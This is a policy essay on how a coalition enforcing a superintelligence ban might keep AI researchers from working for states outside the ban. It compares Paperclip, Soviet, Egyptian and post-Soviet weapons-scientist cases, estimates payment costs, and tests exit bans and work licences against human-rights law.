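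Paperclip recruits had usually agreed to come, and some scientists declined because they wanted to rebuild German research. Those who accepted were less free than ordinary immigrants. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, entered in 1947 without a valid visa and remained in military custody while an officer reported on his behaviour and investigators read his letters. In 1949 the army sent him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls with an escort so that he could re-enter legally. He became a citizen in 1954 and later recruited other Europeans for the army. Salaries well above West German ones were a main attraction. The contracts did not bind recruits permanently. Georg Joos, a physicist from the Zeiss optics company, went home after a few years, and the semiconductor physicist Kurt Lehovec left government work in 1952 for better pay in industry.

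In September 1946 President Truman approved the programme on condition that it excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi or had actively supported the regime. This would have ruled out several of the people the armed forces most wanted, so the agency in charge had unfavourable security reports rewritten. The first report on Wernher von Braun, the leader of Germany's V-2 rocket programme and a former SS officer, described him as a potential security threat, and a later version was much milder. Arthur Rudolph had managed production at the factory where concentration-camp prisoners built V-2s. He went on to manage the Saturn V moon rocket, and left the United States in 1984 rather than fight a case over the prisoners' treatment. Ziegler took up his American contract before a German denazification court reached a verdict, and the court closed his case because he was absent.

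A coalition enforcing a superintelligence ban would face the same temptation. Researchers who had secretly run banned training experiments would be among the most useful recruits for a state outside the ban, so the coalition would especially want to hire them. If it offered them money and an amnesty, it would undermine the penalties it had promised for everyone else.

### The Soviet removals of October 1946

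The Soviet Union took German specialists by force. Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers and security police went to their homes across the Soviet zone of Germany, told them to pack, and put them on trains with their furniture. They removed more than 2,500 scientists, engineers and technicians that day, along with about 4,000 relatives. They also took Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to von Braun, who had chosen to work for the Soviets because they had let him stay in Germany.

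American conduct was similar in some ways. When the US Army withdrew from Jena in 1945 to let Soviet forces in, it took scientists with it, many of whom had little choice. Hagmann puts the number of them in the town of Heidenheim at 400, not counting their families. But specialists in the American zone could usually turn down a job in the United States, unlike families in the Soviet zone, who could not refuse to board the train.

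Gröttrup's group was useful at first. In late 1947 its members helped Soviet engineers launch captured V-2s from Kapustin Yar and find a fault in the guidance system. Most of the group then lived on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, and designed missiles that the Soviet Union never built. Sergei Korolev's engineers, whose missiles did fly, questioned the Germans and borrowed some ideas but told them almost nothing in return. Historians still argue about how much those ideas mattered. The Germans clearly saved the Soviet Union time in copying the V-2, but there is much less evidence that they shaped later Soviet missiles.

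Soviet officials kept the German rocket specialists away from secret work for a year or more before letting them leave, so that what they knew would be out of date. Most went home between 1951 and 1953, years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

The waiting period was less effective for another captured specialist. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped to develop a new uranium centrifuge in the Soviet Union and returned to the West in 1956 after a similar period away from secret work. He then rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. European centrifuges, including those whose designs Abdul Qadeer Khan copied at Urenco, descended from his work. Rocket design had advanced while the Germans waited on their island, but the West still had no centrifuge as good as Zippe's. If a ban had stopped progress in AI, former researchers' knowledge would be more likely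 to stay useful, as Zippe's did.

### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Egypt in the early 1960s is the closest historical parallel to a state outside a superintelligence ban. It had few rocket engineers but could pay foreign ones. Their home government disapproved of the work but had no law against it. From about 1960 President Nasser's government hired people connected with a jet-propulsion institute in Stuttgart, including its head, Eugen Sänger, and the rocket engineer Wolfgang Pilz. In July 1962 Egypt fired its first large rockets.

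Estimates of the number of Germans varied widely. According to JTA's *Adenauer to Issue Statement on German Scientists Working in Egypt* (1963), the West German government counted "about ten" academic scientists on the rockets, not including Sänger, whom it had already persuaded to stop. The magazine Der Spiegel counted nearly 500 German technicians, but it included people who built jet aircraft, so both numbers may be right.

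Israel, whose cities the rockets might have reached, tried to frighten the engineers into leaving. Heinz Krug, the Stuttgart institute's manager, vanished in Munich in September 1962. JTA's *Interpol Reports Egypt Kidnaped German Rocket Expert in Munich* shows that suspicion first fell on Egypt, but in 2018 the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that agents of the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had abducted and killed Krug. In November 1962 a letter bomb maimed Pilz's secretary in Cairo, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at the rocket factory. A gunman later shot at Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist, near his home in West Germany and missed. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened the daughter of another engineer, Paul Goercke, to make him come home. A Swiss court sentenced the two men to short prison terms, and the head of the Mossad lost his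 job over the scandal.

JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported in late 1964 that leading Germans in Cairo put their number at about 500, though popular accounts often credit these attacks with driving the Germans out by the end of 1963. The violence may even have kept some of them there. JTA's *Bonn Refuses to Guarantee Safety of German Scientists Leaving Egypt* reported that Pilz demanded guarantees of safety and a public expression of regret from Israel before he would return, and that the West German government said it could not guarantee anyone's safety. Krug had disappeared in West Germany and Kleinwächter had been attacked there, so going home would not have seemed much safer than staying.

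West Germany also considered a conduct ban. In the spring of 1963, members of its three parliamentary parties prepared a bill that would have required Germans to get permission before working abroad on rockets or on atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The economics ministry warned that prosecutors would struggle to prove what someone had done in Egypt and that engineers could easily evade the rule. Diplomats feared that Arab states would retaliate by recognising East Germany. JTA's *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from Working for Egypt* (1963) reported that leading members of parliament doubted the law would work. The idea soon returned, but a West German politician said in JTA's *Germany Cannot Prevent Scientists from Working for Nasser, Leader Says* that the constitution had "a provision for absolute freedom of movement". Chancellor Ludwig Erhard said much the same in 1964.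 Parliament never passed the law, but JTA's *Bonn Acts on Israel's Complaint Against German Experts in Egypt* reported that Erhard had ordered changes to the passport rules for Germans who did such work in "troubled areas".

The government had more success offering jobs. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* carried unconfirmed reports that West Germany and other Western countries were quietly offering the engineers well-paid posts elsewhere. Two of the ten or so rocket scientists had left, and 120 workers at an aircraft factory, 60% of its staff, had given notice. The Germans who stayed denied that anyone had been lured away and claimed that two people were applying for every vacancy. Their claim about applicants had some basis for junior staff. In early 1965, JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported more than 120 new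 arrivals since December, which was more than the number who had left.

The senior scientists were harder to replace. Pilz secretly left Cairo in 1965, and JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* quotes his lawyer confirming that no German still held a senior post in the missile programme. By then the junior staff were leaving too. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* reports at least 80 departures in five months and attributes them to offers from the West German government and industry, low morale, and Egypt's shortage of foreign currency to pay salaries.

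Nobody can separate the effect of the offers from that of Egypt's money troubles, but the case suggests that a coalition should concentrate on a few senior people, because a state outside the ban can replace technicians much more easily than leaders. It also suggests that recruits cannot make up for everything else a program lacks. In an estimate published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence judged that Egypt might field a few missiles by mid-1964 if it kept getting German help and foreign components, but that they would carry only about 500 pounds and be too inaccurate to matter much militarily.

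### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments reasonably feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) describes one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories in 1996, where staff earned about $30 a month and had not been paid for five months. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, later admitted that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

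The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed on a similar centre in Kyiv. Both paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains how the money reached them:

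- A team of scientists wrote a proposal, and their own government had to approve it.
- American reviewers checked its scientific quality and looked for hidden military uses. They turned down a rocket for launching several satellites at once, since it could also have launched several warheads.
- The United States normally paid for a project alone only if at least half the team were senior weapons scientists.
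- The centre paid each scientist directly, at $20 to $22 a day tax-free. The average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

The American projects paid scientists $22 a day, or less than $5,000 for a full year of 220 working days. In 2000 the projects reached about 6,500 senior scientists, out of a total of between 30,000 and 75,000. The State Department thought that all the donors together had reached about half of the total.

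The centres paid for only part of most scientists' time. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American projects in 2000 worked on them for 100 days or fewer. The contracts did not forbid the scientists to do weapons research for their institutes during the rest of the year, and auditors had no right to ask about it. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the United States could not fund their scientists. A coalition would have the same difficulty with AI researchers in a country outside the ban, because that country could forbid them to accept the coalition's money.

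The United States also let a small number of scientists immigrate. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which U.S. Congress (1992) passed that October, allowed up to 750 immigrant visas for scientists with suitable expertise, not counting their spouses and children. Unlike most skilled immigrants, these scientists did not need a job offer, according to an official memo reproduced in AILA's *Sunset of Soviet Scientist Classification* (1996). The Immigration and Naturalization Service (1995) was still issuing an interim rule for the scheme a year before it expired in October 1996. Officials had to refuse any petition they had not approved by then. Congress revived the scheme in 2002 and raised the limit to 950.

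A visa of this kind has an advantage over a grant because the scientist leaves the place where a hostile government could most easily recruit them. It can also harm the country they leave. Under a superintelligence ban, such visas would be most useful for researchers who are citizens of a non-participant state and want to emigrate.

Later work on the science centres recognised that knowledge could also spread without emigration. National Academies experts warned that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs could do great damage and that scientists could pass on information while travelling or over the internet. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the concern had shifted to foreigners who came to Russia to learn. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

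### Whether Russian scientists would have gone

The best evidence on whether grants changed anyone's plans is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they asked 602 physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About a fifth said they would.

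Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that the respondents worked at twenty institutes and that half had received Western grants. Among those with grants, 12% would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without. Older scientists, women and people who lived near Moscow were less willing to move. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

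Ball concluded that "the programs work". The comparison supports this but cannot prove it, because donors did not award the grants at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better English, more Western friends and other prospects. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a conference paper on the same survey, makes that explanation more likely, because it found that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. If money alone had kept people at home, Russian grants should have helped too. Contact with Western colleagues may have mattered more than the money, or Western donors may have picked people who were never going to leave.

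There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. A State Department programme for the Moscow centre funded it to find out whether its own support was working. The nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the people who had designed warheads. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran would not necessarily have taken one.

If AI researchers answered in the same proportions, 12% would be 18 people out of a critical group of 150, or 600 out of 5,000. The comparison is rough because the Russian scientists in the survey were choosing between poverty and a foreign salary, but it suggests that a coalition that paid everybody should still expect some to be open to leaving.

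### Whether the grants kept weapons teams together

Critics argued that the money preserved the institutes it was meant to make harmless. In an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2011), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said the Moscow centre had probably undone any good it did "by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". In 2008 Congress also objected that some of the institutes were working on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant.

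A related American programme, run by the Energy Department, gave the critics their best evidence. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects, which had paid about 6,450 people. More than half claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) quotes the charge that the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. It also reports that 97% of the programme's spending on projects in Libya had stayed in the department's own laboratories.

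Defenders replied that the institutes would have survived in some form and that a Russian weapons laboratory was a smaller danger than an Iranian one. Adriaan van der Meer, who ran the Moscow centre, credited it with building a civilian research community in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. The reply is fairly convincing for the early 1990s. Weiner found that American money was then the main or only income for some weapons scientists, and determined whether some institutes survived. By 2007 Russia's economy had recovered, and a senior official at the country's atomic energy agency told the auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. The department disagreed that it needed to reassess the programme.

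The programmes were much less successful at creating lasting jobs. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 to discourage the spread of Soviet weapons expertise, and Weiner concludes that few of the efforts to create jobs or convert institutes succeeded. She blames American departments for designing programmes around their own interests. Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which had by then paid out more than $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*.

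The objection would be more serious under a superintelligence ban. A former frontier team that stayed together on government salaries could restart its old work within weeks if the ban collapsed, and other participants would notice. Paying the members to work in separate places would reduce this risk. But many safety projects need people who are used to working together, so a coalition that split up every team would lose some of the research it was paying for.

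### What it would cost to pay AI researchers

If the coalition paid each researcher $1 million a year to do permitted work, it would spend $150 million a year on the 150 or so people critical to frontier AI, or $5 billion a year on all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. The American programmes for Soviet weapons expertise cost about $1.2 billion over seventeen years. The coalition would spend that much in eight years on the smaller group, or within three months on the larger one. Either scheme would cost far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies now spend on data centres each year.

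A million dollars would still be a pay cut for many of these people. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 employees. The company had told investors to expect its total stock awards to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030, so the total was probably higher in 2026. The most sought-after researchers earn far more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, and roughly doubled the offer after he refused.

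These salaries would not last under a ban, because they reflect what companies expect to earn from more powerful AI, and much of the pay is in shares that would lose value if governments halted the work. A former frontier engineer would mostly be choosing between an ordinary software job, the coalition's offer and a job in a non-participant state. The coalition's million dollars is several times what most software engineers earn, so it would easily beat the ordinary software job.

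Whether it would beat the third depends on how much the other state wanted a few particular people. The coalition doesn't know which researchers that state will choose to approach, so it may have to raise everyone's pay. The table compares a state that hires twenty people with a coalition that matches its offer for everyone on a list.

| Yearly pay per person | State outside hires 20 | Coalition pays 150 | Coalition pays 5,000 |
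|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | $150 million | $5 billion |
| $10 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 million | $2 billion | $15 billion | $500 billion |

A rich state could afford any of the figures in its column, and it would not run short of foreign currency as Egypt did. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, so $2 billion would be about 0.2 per cent of it. The coalition could match $10 million a year for the 150 without much difficulty. Matching even that offer for all 5,000 would be hard to justify, and spending $500 billion would be absurd.

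The coalition would not have to match every offer in full. Most people prefer not to move their families to a country under sanctions, and some would refuse on principle to do work they thought might kill everyone. Researchers also want chips to run experiments on, which a state outside the ban might not have. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed the figure. He joined Meta a few months later, so a researcher who refuses an offer may still leave.

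Unlike the science centres, which could offer nuclear physicists more work in physics, the coalition could not let AI researchers continue the research it had banned. The nearest substitute is placements in safety research, which the MIRI draft would fund. These placements would need to offer interesting problems and enough monitored computing power as well as good salaries, or the most ambitious researchers would be the first to leave.

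### Who gets paid, and for what

A scheme for 150 people would leave out nearly everyone the ban put out of work. A data-centre technician or a junior engineer would get nothing, despite losing a job for the same reason as a famous researcher. A scientist who had left a frontier laboratory a year earlier because the work seemed too dangerous would also get nothing. Many people would find it unfair that the largest payments went to those who had done the most to create the danger. A government could partly address this complaint by offering ordinary redundancy pay and retraining to everyone affected, and keeping the special payments for people whose knowledge was a real risk.

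The payments would also reward anybody who threatened to leave. If an offer from abroad were enough to get a researcher onto the list, researchers would seek such offers, and states outside the ban could make them cheaply to drive up the coalition's costs. Deitke did nothing wrong by turning down Meta's first offer, but the larger offer that followed shows how much a refusal can be worth. Laboratories might also recruit new people into sensitive fields to keep receiving the money, as the Russian institutes did.

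A coalition could prevent people from qualifying for payment by entering the field late or threatening to leave if it fixed the rules before the ban began. It could base eligibility on work done by a set date, publish a single pay scale, and refuse to change the scale when a researcher received a foreign offer. The coalition would then sometimes lose a researcher it could have kept for a few million dollars more. It might reasonably keep a small reserve for such cases, but the researchers all know each other, so the reserve would not stay secret for long.

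The contracts should also cover more of a researcher's time than the science centres did. A person who accepts $1 million a year could agree to report all other paid work and to repay the money if they did banned research. Anyone who found these terms too intrusive could decline the contract. But a foreign court might not enforce repayment, and a state that wanted the researcher badly enough could repay the money for them. It would work better to pay in instalments and hold back part of the money until the contract ended.

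Payments would need to continue for as long as the knowledge was dangerous, which could be decades under a long ban. At $1 million each per year, ignoring inflation, twenty years would cost $3 billion for the 150 and $100 billion for the 5,000. Permanent posts in universities, inspection agencies and hospitals would cost less and give people a reason to stay after the special payments ended. The American departments had the same plan for Soviet scientists and mostly failed to carry it out. An experienced programmer, however, should be much easier to re-employ than a warhead designer.

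## Testing a restriction against the right to leave a country

A rule that stops people from leaving a country raises serious problems in human rights law, while job offers raise few because a researcher can refuse them. Most countries have promised by treaty to let people leave, and courts in Europe and the United States have ruled against travel bans on people whom governments considered dangerous.

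### The right to leave and its limits

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. Article 12 makes everyone "free to leave any country, including his own". A government may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights and freedoms. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the Covenant.

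The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how to judge a restriction. The committee is a group of independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant. Its comments are not binding, but courts often rely on them. A restriction must meet these tests:

- The law sets out precise criteria and does not give officials unlimited discretion.
- The restriction helps to protect the interest that justifies it.
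- No less intrusive measure could achieve the same result.
- The harm to the person is proportionate to the interest at stake.
- The restriction does not discriminate, for example by national origin or political opinion.
- Officials and courts apply the same tests to each case, decide quickly and give reasons.

The committee adds that freedom to leave must not depend on the traveller's purpose or length of stay, and that people have a right to choose their destination. Among the common abuses it lists are requiring statements from employers or relatives and requiring invitations from abroad. Soviet applicants had to produce all of these.

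The committee says that a government fails the tests if it stops someone from leaving merely because that person holds state secrets. It had already objected in 1992, in its *Concluding Observations* on Belarus, to draft exit-visa rules for people with such knowledge. The word "merely" means that a restriction might still pass if the government has other evidence, such as a plan to sell what the person knows.

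The Covenant binds the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Israel. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties but has written the Covenant into its own law. The United States declared when it ratified in 1992 that these rights would not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so a researcher there would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. China, which has the strictest known travel controls on AI researchers, signed in 1998 but has never ratified, so the rule largely does not bind it. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have not joined either. A researcher who moved to one of these countries would have less protection if its government later refused to let them leave.

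### Russian secrets in the European Court

Most European countries have also accepted Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to leave in almost the same words as the Covenant but has a court whose judgments are binding. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, signed the protocol but never ratified it. Russia was bound by it until 2022. The cases closest to a bar on AI researchers arose from Russia's five-year bar on foreign travel by people who had seen state secrets.

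In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Arkadiy Bartik, who had worked since 1977 for a state company that developed rockets. He resigned in August 1996 and handed in his secret papers. Early in 1997 he asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. Officials refused him one until 2001, five years after he had last seen classified material. By then he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years.

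The judges accepted that the travel ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim. They ruled against Russia because they could find no link between the ban and the protection of secrets. The Soviet Union had designed such bans as part of a system that also censored letters and stopped people from meeting foreigners unsupervised. By the 1990s Bartik could write to foreigners or talk to them in Moscow, so keeping him away from his father did little to protect any secret. The Russian courts had considered only whether the information was still sensitive, not why Bartik wanted to travel or whether a milder restriction would be enough.

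Russia seemed to have a better case in *Soltysyak v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. Sergey Soltysyak was a military officer at the Baikonur launch site who knew the results of secret rocket tests. He had signed a contract accepting a possible travel ban and received a 20% pay rise for handling secrets. After he retired in 2004, officials refused him a passport for about five years. The government argued that foreign agents or terrorists might abduct him. The judges called this "mere conjecture" because nobody had assessed his individual risk. They also repeated that he could pass on secrets without going abroad or meeting anyone.

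The European Court of Human Rights decided ten more applications in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), which shows how badly a blanket rule can fit the people it covers. Gennadiy Berkovich, an air-defence engineer, had travelled to France, China and Greece for his employer while he knew current secrets, but could not take a holiday abroad after he left the job. Igor Boldyrev had visited his elderly parents in Estonia more than ten times while serving in the army. After he left, officials refused him a passport, and a Moscow court ruled that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died in 2009, and he could not go to her funeral.

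Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that officials must consider the particular information, how sensitive it still was and the purpose of the trip. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russian courts still checked only the formalities. It also said Russia needed an especially compelling justification because it was the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 members that still barred holders of secrets from private travel abroad.

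### Skill that cannot go by email

In their main argument, the judges assume that a secret can be sent abroad without the person who knows it. This is true of a missile's range or a passage of training code, but less true of tacit knowledge. Berkovich's case provides some evidence of this. According to the Moscow court, his employer had sent him abroad because the work needed his "personal participation" and nobody who knew fewer secrets could replace him.

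A government could therefore argue that an exit bar on AI researchers would protect more than Russia's bar did. But a researcher at home could still watch a foreign team's experiment on a shared screen and advise the team on what to try next. If the government monitored researchers' communications to stop this, it would rebuild much of the system that the judges associated with the Soviet Union.

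The argument from tacit knowledge also applies mainly to long stays. If skill takes months or years to pass on, a researcher will pass on very little of it during a two-week visit to a sick parent. The argument could support a limit on working for a foreign laboratory, but it weakens the case for banning ordinary travel.

The European cases leave that possibility open because all concerned private trips. In *Bartik*, the court mentioned that Armenia and Ukraine still restricted permanent emigration by people who had held secrets, but did not say whether those rules were lawful. The court has never ruled on a law that lets a scientist travel freely but forbids a particular job at the destination.

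### What American courts allow

American law on the subject starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The State Department had refused a passport to Rockwell Kent, an artist who wanted to attend a peace meeting in Helsinki, because it considered him a Communist. The justices held, five to four, that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. The government can limit it only under a law passed by Congress that gives officials adequate standards to follow. The justices did not decide how far Congress could go or what powers the government has in wartime.

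The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles* on the same day as *Kent*. Weldon Dayton, a physicist, had been refused a passport to do experimental research in India. Officials had cited his links to Communists and to people suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring. The Court reversed the refusal because the official findings gave only reasons that *Kent* had ruled out. The justices later observed that the findings mentioned nothing Dayton had done, only whom he knew or supported. Past employment at an AI laboratory has a similar weakness as a ground for refusal, because it shows where someone worked but not what they intend to do.

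In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for a passport. It did so because the law applied regardless of what members knew, how active they were, where they wanted to go and why. A member would commit a crime by applying for a passport to read manuscripts in Oxford, but would not need a passport to go to Latin America and plot against the United States.

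Courts have been more willing to uphold bans on travel to particular countries. Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to satisfy his curiosity and become a better-informed citizen, but the State Department refused him permission. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), by six votes to three according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The restriction applied to every citizen for reasons of foreign policy, so it did not single anyone out for their beliefs. In 1978, however, Congress barred the government from restricting passports by country except in cases of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers, unless another law allows it. A president who wanted to stop Americans from travelling to a non-participant state would probably need such a law.

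The government's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's staff and had travelled widely to identify them. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation covering people whose activities abroad are likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy, and offered him a hearing in West Germany at five days' notice. The Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. It held that freedom to travel abroad is "subordinate" to national security and foreign policy concerns, and that written reasons and a prompt hearing afterwards were enough.

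The same regulation might cover an American helping a foreign laboratory towards superintelligence. But Agee had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that he was causing serious damage, so the justices did not have to decide how much proof the government needs. An AI researcher would almost certainly dispute causing such damage. Revoking a passport may also achieve little against someone already abroad. Grenada and then Nicaragua gave Agee passports, and he kept travelling. A state outside the ban could do the same for a valuable scientist.

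Presidents can also act without a new statute in some cases, but the emergency law behind most American sanctions exempts transactions that are ordinarily part of travel. Foreigners have weaker protection, because federal regulations allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy might use that person's scientific training against American defence. The government used much the same power against Qian Xuesen, and a president could try to use it to enforce a superintelligence ban.

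### A five-year bar on leaving

Suppose a legislature considers this clause:

> Anyone who has worked at a leading AI laboratory may not go abroad for five years after leaving that job.

The clause could meet the requirement of a clear law if an annex named the laboratories, because "leading" is too vague by itself. It also has a legitimate aim, since preventing a disaster would count as protecting national security and other people's right to life.

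The clause does much worse on effectiveness. It would stop researchers from working in person at a foreign laboratory, which is useful if tacit skill matters, but they could still advise that laboratory from home. A court that followed *Bartik* would ask the government to explain what the clause added to a ban on the work itself.

The clause would probably fail the requirement to use the least intrusive measure. It forbids travel even for holidays, funerals and conferences, and even between participant states, where banned research would be illegal anyway. It also covers everyone who worked at a laboratory, including lawyers and accountants, although probably only a small fraction of them have critical knowledge. Foreign employees could not go home. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks hardly anything can justify keeping people out of their own country, and although that rule is aimed mainly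 at the home country, it shows how hard it would be to justify stopping them from returning.

An American court would probably strike the clause down too. Congress would have authorised the restriction, as *Kent* requires, but the clause applies regardless of knowledge, purpose or destination, as the law in *Aptheker* did. Judges are unlikely to save it by applying it only to the most dangerous people. The government asked for this in *Aptheker* because the two people who sued were leaders of the Communist Party, but the justices declined to rewrite the law.

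### A two-year licence for named people

The second clause is much narrower:

> For two years after the government names them on a list, people must obtain a licence before taking AI work in a non-participant state.

People on the list could visit a non-participant state, or live there and work in another field, such as teaching history. The clause therefore restricts work more than movement, and Article 12 might hardly apply if the government enforced the clause by prosecuting people who worked without a licence. Article 12 would apply more clearly if border officers required listed people to explain why they were travelling, or if officials kept their passports while they waited for a decision.

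Limits on work can still breach human rights. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Lithuania, which had barred two former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years. The judges thought such a wide ban seriously affected the men's private lives. The licence clause is also too wide, because "AI work" includes work on software that schedules hospital appointments. The clause should cover only restricted research, which the MIRI draft defines in some detail.

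The statute should also set criteria for putting people on the list, such as direct knowledge of unpublished training methods that would significantly help a non-participant state. Country of birth should not be one of the criteria. If a minister could name anybody who seemed dangerous, the law would give officials the unlimited discretion that both the UN committee and *Kent* reject.

The clause is likely to be more effective than the travel bar because it covers the work that creates the danger. As drafted, it misses people who work remotely from home for an employer in a non-participant state. Changing the wording to "work for an employer in a non-participant state" would cover them. Like every conduct ban, the clause would be weak against people who leave for good, and their lawyers would argue that the government could use chip controls or better pay instead. If it had evidence, the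 government could answer that it was already using both and that they left a gap.

The two-year limit lightens the burden on the researcher, but knowledge may go out of date slowly under a ban, so a sceptical judge could ask what a two-year delay achieves. The government would need to show that the delay matters, for instance because inspectors would by then be tracking most large clusters, or because the researcher's practical skills would have faded. Otherwise, it would need the power to renew an order after reviewing the person's case again.

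The clause could also fail if officials take too long to handle applications, because the UN committee criticises unreasonable delays. The law should set a deadline of perhaps 30 days and treat an application as approved if officials miss it. With these changes, courts in both Europe and the United States would probably uphold the clause, which resembles the nuclear licensing rules that Americans already obey.

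### Whether the risk of extinction changes the result

Supporters of a ban could argue that no court has ever weighed a danger this large. If keeping one researcher at home reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, given a world population of about 8 billion. That seems to outweigh any inconvenience to the researcher.

The size of the danger helps the government when a court weighs the harm to the researcher against the interest at stake. It also affects whether a less intrusive measure is available, because a milder rule counts as an alternative only if it can achieve the same result. If a travel bar prevented a few departures that a licence requirement would miss, the government could argue that it needed both the bar and the requirement because extinction was at stake.

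But the calculation depends on a made-up probability. A government could use the same figure to justify reading every engineer's email or confining engineers to their homes. Courts ask for evidence that the restriction reduces the danger. The judges in *Soltysyak* rejected a guess about kidnapping, and the regulation in *Agee* required that damage be likely. A travel bar might increase the risk if it made researchers unwilling to join inspections or report a secret training run. The justices in *Aptheker* repeated the line that the Constitution "is not a suicide pact", but struck down the travel ban because a narrower law could have protected the country.

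Most of the rights in these treaties also have an emergency exception. Article 4 of the Covenant lets a government derogate from a right (suspend it in part) during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and must notify the other parties. It can suspend the right to leave, but not the rule against punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, so even in an emergency it could not prosecute researchers for work they did before the superintelligence ban. The European Convention has a similar exception.

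Superintelligence might qualify as such an emergency even before anyone had built it. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain suspended part of the European Convention so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the European Court accepted that Britain had faced an emergency and said a state did not have to wait for disaster before acting. It still ruled against the detentions, because Britain had locked up only foreigners although some of its own citizens posed a similar threat. A travel bar that applied only to foreign AI researchers would be open to the same objection.

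Even in an emergency, the five-year bar would be hard to defend, because a measure is not strictly required if a licence for a few people would work nearly as well. In its 2001 comment on emergencies, the UN committee says that the ordinary power to restrict movement is usually enough in a crisis such as a natural disaster, and that emergency measures must be temporary. A ban on superintelligence might last for decades, and it is hard to call a situation an emergency for that long.

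For shorter periods, democracies have barred their own citizens from leaving. From March 2020 to November 2021, Australia stopped most citizens and permanent residents from going abroad without an exemption, to keep travellers from bringing COVID-19 home. An Australian court upheld the rule. But it lasted less than two years, and travel was much more directly linked to infection than a researcher's holiday is to superintelligence. Still, the example suggests that a government could defend a travel freeze of a few weeks at the start of a ban, covering only people with critical knowledge, while officials decided who needed an individual order.

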